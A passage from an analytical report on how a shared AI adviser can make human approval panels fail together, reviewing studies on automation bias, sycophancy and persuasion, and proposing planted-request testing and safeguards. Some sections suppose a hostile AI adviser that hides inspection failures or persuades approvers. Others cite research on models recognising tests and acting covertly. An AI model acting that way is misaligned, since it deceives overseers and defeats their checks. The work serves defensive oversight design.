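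This is good evidence that a shared adviser doesn't have to make people's errors more alike, although it depends on only five scans that the system got wrong. It is weaker evidence about wrongful approvals. Approving a bad request is like calling a cancer benign, and trainees who had AI help only while classifying missed about 29% of cancers, compared with 21% for unaided trainees. Their overall accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms. The counts of shared errors combine misses and false alarms, so the AI may have made joint misses more common. Even if misses were independent, the chance that two trainees both missed a cancer would have risen from about 4% to 9%.

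Using the AI only in the workshop made trainees more accurate when they later worked without it. But their committees fell 6.4 points short of independence, slightly further than committees of trainees who had never used it. A second experiment, with 240 other trainees and a simpler AI display in the workshop, found a similarly small difference. An organization that trains its approvers with one AI system may therefore lead them to make some of the same mistakes, even if none of them consults it about a request.

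### Physicians using the same software

Physicians followed wrong advice much more often in a study of fetal ultrasound. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 US physicians to read the same 750 images twice, at least four weeks apart, once with Sonio's software and once without. Some of the researchers work for Sonio. With the software, the physicians missed 12% of abnormal findings instead of 46%. Their agreement with one another rose from 0.26 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But when the software missed an abnormality, the physicians followed its wrong reading 70% of the time.

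These figures allow a rough estimate of how often two physicians would miss the same abnormality. The software was wrong in 12% of cases, and about a quarter of those errors were misses. If a "case" is an image, the software missed about 9% of the abnormalities. If physicians also decide independently whether to follow the software, whatever it shows, two of them would both miss about 5% of abnormalities, nearly four times the 1.3% given by multiplying their individual miss rates. Without the software, two physicians would both have missed 21% if their errors were independent, and probably more because some images are hard for everybody.

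The software probably made it much rarer for two physicians to miss the same abnormality, while making their errors less independent. But when the software misses an abnormality, two physicians would both miss it about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and a hostile requester would look for cases like these.

The physicians followed wrong advice about twice as often as He and colleagues' trainees, and the reason isn't clear. The trainees were competing for accuracy prizes, while the physicians spent only 23 seconds on each image with the software, down from 40 without it. The physicians' software may also have made mistakes that were harder to spot.

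*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found only small increases in agreement between readers, such as from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents, and none was statistically significant. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found a larger increase, from 0.52 to 0.74 among seven radiologists. But readers also agree when they are both right, so these figures don't show whether their mistakes overlap.

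The fracture study does show that people with a shared adviser can still overrule it. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. This count leaves out the images on which most of the radiologists accepted the AI's mistake. An older study, *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), comes closer to counting such shared mistakes. It was rare for most of its pathologists to accept the same false alarm from the AI, so a majority vote removed many of the false alarms that individuals accepted.

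Distrust of AI may also help people avoid repeating its mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readings made after an AI system's first reading with those made after a colleague's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that first reading. But the AI's first readings were less accurate overall, and the final decisions that followed them were also less accurate (80.8% compared with 85.0%).

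In all these studies the advice was wrong by accident, but *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberately misleading advice. Its 17 participants watched a simulated drone flight and had a few seconds to identify each object as a target or not. The colour of a marker on the object showed the AI's classification. With an AI that responded at once, participants were right 87% of the time when the marker was correct and 50% when it was deceptive. With a slower, more accurate AI, the figures were 90% and 61%. The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. When the markers were deceptive, teams of eight were right 74% of the time with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one.

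The team results don't establish Baker and colleagues' conclusion that the fast AI made people's errors highly correlated. Eight independent people deciding by simple majority, with ties broken at random, would have been right only about 50% and 73% of the time, and the simulated teams did better than that. One likely reason is that the simulation weighted members' answers by their response times. The two AI systems differed in accuracy as well as speed, so timing alone may not explain the difference. The study does show that a false cue can make individuals much less accurate, especially when they have little time.

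### When people with opposite leanings converge

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether AI systems push users further in whatever direction they already lean, as many people worry they do because they tend to agree with users. If so, an AI might keep a cautious approver and a permissive one in disagreement. The study used about 1,500 US adults and 30 decision tasks, such as forecasting a company's earnings or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then discussed the decision with an AI system for about three minutes in some tasks and decided without one in others.

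About 62% of the considerations the AI raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the AI than without it, which closed about a fifth of the gap between them. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of the AI instructed to be more supportive, which raised the share of considerations supporting the user's leaning to 77%. The convergence then shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.03 standard deviations, but the groups didn't move further apart than they would have without AI. When the researchers put the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of them favoured the user's leaning, but less than this version did.

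The convergence surprised most specialists. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a flattering AI would drive the two groups apart. The survey had just asked them about the topic, which may have made them expect more harm from flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned useful facts from the AI and mostly allowed for its bias. Convergence was greater when the AI raised more opposing arguments and stated more objective facts.

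This favours the view that shared advice makes people alike, but people can be alike on average without making the same mistakes. Suppose a permissive approver passes 30% of bad requests and a cautious one passes 10%, and after consulting the AI each passes 20%. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad requests now get past both approvers, up from 3%. If they always err on the same requests, 20% get past both. Each approver's average is 20% in either case, so we cannot tell from the averages whether they make the same mistakes. Many of the experiment's tasks also had no correct answer, so participants could not make mistakes on them.

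Convergence could weaken a panel even if its members' mistakes were uncorrelated. An AI that moves everyone towards the middle would make the strictest approver more lenient. It could also make a lenient approver stricter, but that may not fully offset the loss, as the rise from 3% to 4% shows.

### Analysts, forecasters and panels of AI advisers

Approvers who each ask the same AI for an analysis of a request may think they have several independent opinions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined how much repeated analyses by the same AI differ. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to two AI systems that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times.

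Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run. With neutral instructions, 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. That share rose to 90% when the researchers told it to look for supporting results, although its numerical estimates barely changed. The conclusions changed at the last step, because many runs left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

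If three approvers had each read a separate neutral run, all three would have seen a favourable verdict about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 73% with the slanted instruction. Comparing the methods would not have revealed the problem, because they did differ. No people worked with the AI systems in this study, so it did not measure how many readers would have accepted the verdict. It is still a reason to worry about an office that issues one standard prompt, especially if the prompt asks for the case in favour.

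Forecasting studies have found little evidence that shared advice makes people's errors more alike, but few have looked for it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. This result doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more alike. Spiro found no change in how widely the Metaculus community's forecasts varied across questions after ChatGPT launched.

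Spiro also compared how human and model errors were distributed across five subject areas. The two distributions had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the earlier correlation suggests that models may have learned some of their errors from human writing. If so, an approver could make the same errors as an AI system without ever consulting it, and would be less likely to notice them in its advice.

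An approver can also consult several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Three advisers helped more than one, but five helped no more than three. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused.

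Agreement among advisers is most dangerous when they are all wrong, and even a single adviser can make an approver overconfident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people can make worse decisions with an AI than without it if they treat its opinion as independent of their own when both are partly based on the same information. For example, an approver might read a misleading file, ask an AI about the same file, and treat its answer as independent confirmation.

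### How far conversations with AI move people

An AI that tries to persuade people can change their opinions substantially. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each discuss one of 707 political issues with an AI that was trying to change their minds. The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

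Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average and never more than one. This is some evidence against the fear that an assistant could use what approvers confide in it to persuade each of them separately. However, the AI had only people's initial opinions, their reasons and some demographic and political facts. An assistant that someone had confided in for a year would have much more information about them.

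Supplying many factual claims was the most effective way to persuade people. The most persuasive combination produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, with nearly 30% inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. An approver with limited time could check only a few of those 22 claims.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday use with a chatbot they built. Participants had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden persuasion had little effect largely because the subject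 seldom came up, and 40% of the participants assigned to that version never saw it mentioned.

A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to the situation of approvers, who raise the subject themselves when they ask about a request. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to give a balanced view or to present social media more favourably. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So an adviser with a hidden slant can moderately influence someone who asks it about the subject.

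A change of opinion doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed how much people gave to charity when real money was at stake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations led more people to sign real petitions, but the effects on attitudes didn't predict the effects on behaviour. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that, with all five models tested, people chose the promoted option much more often than the 20% expected by chance. The differences between models were not statistically significant, so giving each approver a different model may not help much if someone has instructed all the models to persuade.

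These averages don't measure how often two approvers would give in to the same attempt, which depends partly on how differently people respond. In Velez and colleagues' open conversations, supporters of a basic income moved 0.42 standard deviations towards opposing it, while opponents moved only 0.22 towards supporting it. Such differences help a panel if an argument that sways one approver tends to fail with another. They help less if some people are just easier to persuade in general, because a company might happen to choose three of them as approvers.

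### Experts, high stakes and responsibility

In several of the medical studies, experienced people were less likely to be misled by the AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. The figures also cover only false alarms, and an expert who ignores those might still miss a real problem that the AI doesn't flag.

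*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) found a similar pattern. After clinicians saw the AI's opinion, agreement with it rose by 35 percentage points among trainees and 5 among chief physicians. When the AI was wrong, 10.6% of all assessments changed from right to wrong and 1.9% from wrong to right. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI assistance led specialists to correct 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses but also to abandon some right ones, although every specialist gained overall.

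There is much less evidence about the effects of high stakes and personal responsibility. Trainees in the experiment by He and colleagues were told that the AI could be wrong and that the final judgement was theirs, and they rejected most of its wrong advice. But every group that had AI help while classifying received this warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning was the reason. The image-reading experiments mostly used old cases, in which a mistake could not hurt a patient. An approver who could lose their job over a bad decision might check more carefully, or might rely on the AI's recommendation because it would be easier to defend afterwards.

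Expertise is also specific to a subject. The medical results suggest that a lawyer and a head of security would each resist bad advice best in their own field and would be closer to trainees outside it.

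## How to detect lost independence and what restores it

A company that wants to know whether its approvers still check one another will probably look first at their past decisions. Suppose they cover 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, and each of three approvers approves every sound request and 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, they will typically disagree about two or three of the bad requests and refuse the rest unanimously. If they always make the same mistakes, they will never disagree, and will typically approve one bad request unanimously. Either way, there will be about 990 unanimous approvals. The only sign of lost independence is two or three missing split votes, which nobody is likely to notice.

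Comparing approvers' decisions with the AI's advice isn't enough to show whether they decided independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person agrees with the AI, we can't tell whether they relied on it or would have made the same decision alone. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly depart from its assessment only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials might be deferring too much, or they might reasonably consider an 18% risk high.

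A company can find some of its AI advisers' shared mistakes without knowing which requests were bad. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A company could test its advisers the same way by asking them, in separate sessions, whether a contractor's servers are safe enough and whether they are too risky. The check misses errors when advisers' answers are consistent but wrong, as a misaligned adviser's might well be.

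### The paradox of unanimity

Correlated errors make agreement less informative than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that ten AI judges who all agree provide only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that further agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be true, an effect known as the paradox of unanimity.

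In their main example, witnesses to a crime view a police line-up. The suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair line-up, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt is:

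| Witnesses, all in agreement | If the line-up is certainly fair | With a 1% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 59% |

Even if the suspect is guilty, ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all agree only about once in 700 times. Bias is therefore a more likely explanation when they do, and a biased line-up provides no evidence about guilt. Gunn and colleagues find similar logic in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted defendants whom all its judges condemned. They acknowledge that the judges talked to one another, so their votes were not fully independent.

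The paradox is much weaker for routine approvals, because unanimity is not surprising when people approve nearly every sound request. Suppose half of all requests are sound, and each approver passes 95% of those and 10% of the bad ones. In 1% of cases, an adviser persuades everyone to approve, whatever the request. Three unanimous approvals then make it 98.7% likely that the request is sound, and ten make it 98.4% likely. But if the requests are harder to judge and each approver passes only 70% of the sound ones, the probability that the request is sound falls from 97% with three approvals to 79% with ten. Unanimity should worry a company mainly when careful people would normally disagree.

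These probabilities depend on how common bad requests are, so they don't help if an adversary has chosen the request. Gunn and colleagues make this point about computers that test whether a number is prime, as some encryption requires. Each repetition of the test catches at least three quarters of the numbers that are not prime, but repetition cannot reduce the risk below the chance of a memory error that makes the computer accept every number. They argue that if an adversary supplied the number, we should assume it is not prime and ask how often the test would accept it. For a panel of approvers, the equivalent figure is the joint failure probability.

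### A shortage of disagreement

Too little disagreement can be a warning sign, provided that we know how much to expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should split with at least two on each side. For k advisers, each right with probability a and wrong with probability q = 1 − a, the answer is

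1 − qᵏ⁻¹(ka + q) − aᵏ⁻¹(kq + a)

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that at most one adviser is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, about 95% of questions should produce a split. In simulations, the share fell to 82.5% when the correlation between the scores that determined advisers' answers was 0.2, and to 63% when it was 0.5. The chance that all 14 were wrong rose from 1 in 20 million to about 1 in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and about 1 in 66 at 0.5.

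Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall a "dissent deficit". Easy questions and advisers of unequal accuracy can also produce one, so an analyst has to allow for both. Correlated advisers can also split evenly more often than independent ones. Suppose four advisers are all right on 50% of questions, evenly divided on 40% and all wrong on 10%. Their answers are positively correlated, but they split evenly more often than the 26% expected of independent advisers with the same accuracy. The researchers have not yet tried the method on real panels.

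Most approval panels are too small for a two-against-two split, so a company would have to count every request on which the approvers disagree at all. If three approvers each pass a fraction p of bad requests, and the correlation between any two approvers' decisions is ρ, they will disagree on a fraction 3p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of those requests. With p = 0.1, that is 27% if they are independent and 24.3% if ρ = 0.1. A company would need roughly 2,000 known bad requests to detect this difference reliably. Even then, it could not tell whether the correlation came from smoothly varying susceptibility or from a rare shared shock, because both produce the same amount of disagreement in a panel of three.

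### Testing with planted requests

A company can measure joint failure more directly by planting requests it knows are bad. Every approver should decide on each one, even after a colleague has refused it, because otherwise the company won't learn whether the others would have approved it. Somebody must also be able to stop any planted request that gets through.

With 1,000 planted requests and approvers who each pass 10% of them, the expected numbers of joint failures are:

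| How susceptibility varies | Two particular approvers both fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (independent) | 10 | 1 |
| Smoothly, ρ = 0.1 | 19 | 5 |
| Shared shock, ρ = 0.1 | 19 | 12 |

Independent approvers would all fail together four or more times in only about 2% of such trials, so a count of 8 or 12 would be strong evidence of dependence. But a count of 8 would do little to distinguish the smooth pattern from the shared shock, because it is about equally likely under both. Smaller trials can easily miss dependence. With 100 planted requests, the shared shock would produce no joint failures in 31% of trials.

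Showing that a panel is safe takes more tests than showing that it is unsafe. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad requests get past every approver, a company needs about 3,000 tests in which none do, or about 4,700 in which one does. At one test per working day, 3,000 tests would take about 12 years. Even a panel that misses only 1 in 10,000 bad requests would have a 26% chance of missing at least one in those 3,000 tests.

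As a partial shortcut, the company could give approvers deliberately misleading AI advice about planted requests. If the approvers never all approved the same request in 300 such tests, the company could be 95% confident that misleading advice leads all of them to approve less than 1% of the time. If it also knew that its real AI adviser misleads people about no more than 10% of bad requests, misleading advice could cause joint failures on at most about 0.1% of bad requests. This calculation leaves out mistakes that approvers make when the advice is good, and real misleading advice may be more persuasive than the test advice. But a panel whose members each followed the AI half the time would fail the test quickly, with about 50 joint failures.

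Frequent planted requests may also keep approvers more alert than they would otherwise be, which changes the conditions the test is meant to measure. A bad request from someone who has studied the adviser's blind spots could also be more likely to win approval than the average planted request.

### What testing cannot establish

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a more general case against relying on tests. They considered N-version programming, or voting among separately written programs, in systems that must be extremely reliable, such as aircraft controls. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be about 1,000 times as frequent as independence would predict, but a team that tested the system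 for 100 years would probably never see one.

The team might conclude that the programs were independent and badly overestimate the system's reliability. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can refute independence when failures are fairly common, but can never confirm it at the very low failure rates required. A more sophisticated model of joint failure has the same problem, because someone would still have to test it at those rates.

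The same difficulty arises with approvers, though the numbers are less extreme. If five independent approvers each pass 10% of bad requests, 1 bad request in 100,000 gets past all of them. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 planted requests. A company can realistically test for a joint failure rate of 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 with much effort, but it should not claim a lower rate just because it has added signatures.

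An AI adviser may also behave better during tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among commercial models, the newest from each developer did best. The researchers asked the question directly, so the scores don't show how often models consider it unprompted.

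An adviser's replies may not reveal whether it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six models differed between tests and ordinary conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of the difference. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

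The evidence is less clear on how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little effect on their answers. A company can make its tests harder to recognize by copying genuine requests and altering one fact. Scripting the misleading advice avoids the problem, but the test then covers only the approvers, not the AI adviser.

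Butler and Finelli conclude that choices between designs for extremely reliable systems have to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning. For approvals, a company can reason about which routes the AI has to each person. This is useful because two checkers can never both fail more often than the better one fails alone, a classical bound that Gorbett and colleagues set out. If one approver passes 10% of bad requests whatever the AI does, no more than 10% can get through, even if the AI completely controls everyone else.

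### Evidence that does not pass through the AI

If the inspectors send their report on the contractor's servers directly to the head of security, the AI can no longer hide the failed inspection by leaving it out of a summary. This closes the briefing channel for that fact and that approver. The report is also the kind of new information that can correct a shared mistaken belief. But the AI can still argue in conversation that the contractor has solved the problem, or use what the head of security has told it in confidence about wanting to seem less obstructive.

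*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that original sources can correct a misleading summary. The researchers showed 278 US adults descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. They had reworded some summaries to reverse their meaning. The summaries influenced people more when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people's opinions moved closer to the reviews.

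It therefore seems best to give approvers the original evidence before the summary, though giving it to them afterward is better than not giving it at all. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so an approver's assurance that a summary made no difference is weak evidence. The experiment concerned opinions about products like dog leashes and garbage bags, and customer reviews are much easier to read than a sixty-page file.

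The main drawback is the time approvers spend reading. A company can reduce this by sending each approver only the documents for their own field, but a person or a fixed rule has to choose those documents. If the AI chooses them, it still controls what the approver knows. Also, a false inspection report would mislead the head of security whether or not the AI was involved.

### A judgement recorded before consulting the AI

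An approver can write down a decision before asking the AI anything. This protects that first judgement from the consultation, but not from an AI summary the approver has already read or from months of earlier conversations. If the approver can change the decision afterwards, the consultation can still influence the final one.

Agudo and colleagues show how much that last gap matters. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read testimony about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a supposed AI system's assessment, which was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

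The advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the people who had seen the assessment from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced the same pattern. But few participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. In the first experiment, those who had judged first ended up choosing "medium" as often as the right answer. Approvers have no middle option, so the results don't show how many would have approved.

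Other evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, making people commit to a judgement first reduces overreliance on AI more reliably than giving them explanations. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three measures meant to stop people from automatically accepting AI advice all failed.

A company would gain more by letting any approver's initial refusal stop the request. Consulting the AI afterwards then cannot reverse that refusal, so the approvers' joint failure rate can't rise above what it would have been without the consultation. But the AI can't help correct mistaken refusals either. If each of three approvers initially and independently refuses 5% of sound requests, the panel will block 14% of them. The company could instead send disputed requests to someone who has not consulted the AI, which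 would cause some delay but allow many of the sound ones to go ahead. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that an outside auditor or committee should examine disagreements between people and AI.

Judging first may also reduce accuracy when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 35% of people who judged first correctly answered both cases that the AI got right, compared with 63% of those who saw the AI's assessment before judging. The larger second experiment found no significant difference.

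The first judgement makes the AI's influence visible even if it isn't binding. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that researchers use. The "switch fraction" is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. If approvers' first judgements are often divided but their final ones are nearly always unanimous, something that happens between the two is producing the agreement. A company could start by reviewing the requests where approvers went from divided to unanimous.

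### An approver who does not use the AI

Keeping one approver away from the AI closes the consultation and confiding channels for that person. It closes the briefing channel only if they also get the original file. The AI might still influence them indirectly if it drafts the request or if colleagues repeat its arguments.

The benefit can be large. In the table below, each approver approves 10% of bad requests when judging alone, and those who consult the AI adviser follow it half the time. The good adviser recommends approving 1% of bad requests, and the hostile one recommends approving all of them. Errors are independent except those from the shared adviser.

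| Members of a three-person panel who consult the AI | Bad requests passed with a good adviser | With a hostile adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.18% | 17% |
| Two | 0.055% | 3.0% |
| One | 0.055% | 0.55% |
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When the AI gives good advice, a panel in which only some approvers consult it does better than one in which all or none do. The approvers who use the AI are more accurate, and the one who doesn't can catch its mistakes. That person doesn't have to be especially good at the job. On a panel of three, having one person work without the AI is still better than having all three use it, as long as that person passes fewer than about a third of bad requests. The advantage shrinks if people and the AI tend to misjudge the same requests. Giving that person another company's model, rather than no AI, would restore only part of the independence.

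*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which people working without AI made fewer errors when the AI was wrong but more when it was right. Participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. On the images that the AI got wrong, people with its help made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. On images that the AI got right, where the balance of dark and light cells was similarly close, people working alone made errors 13% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for those with help. Working without AI can also be slower, as it was for the physicians who read fetal ultrasound images.

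The AI may still influence people after they stop using it. In the second phase of the experiment, people who had worked with the AI in the first phase made errors on 24% of the kind of image it had got wrong, or 15% if they had been warned about its errors. People who had worked alone made errors on 6%. A company should therefore choose someone who has not relied on the system for similar decisions, because asking a regular user to stop for one request may not be enough. Finding such a person will become harder as more staff use AI every day. That person should also decide before hearing from the other approvers, who may pass on the AI's reasoning as their own.
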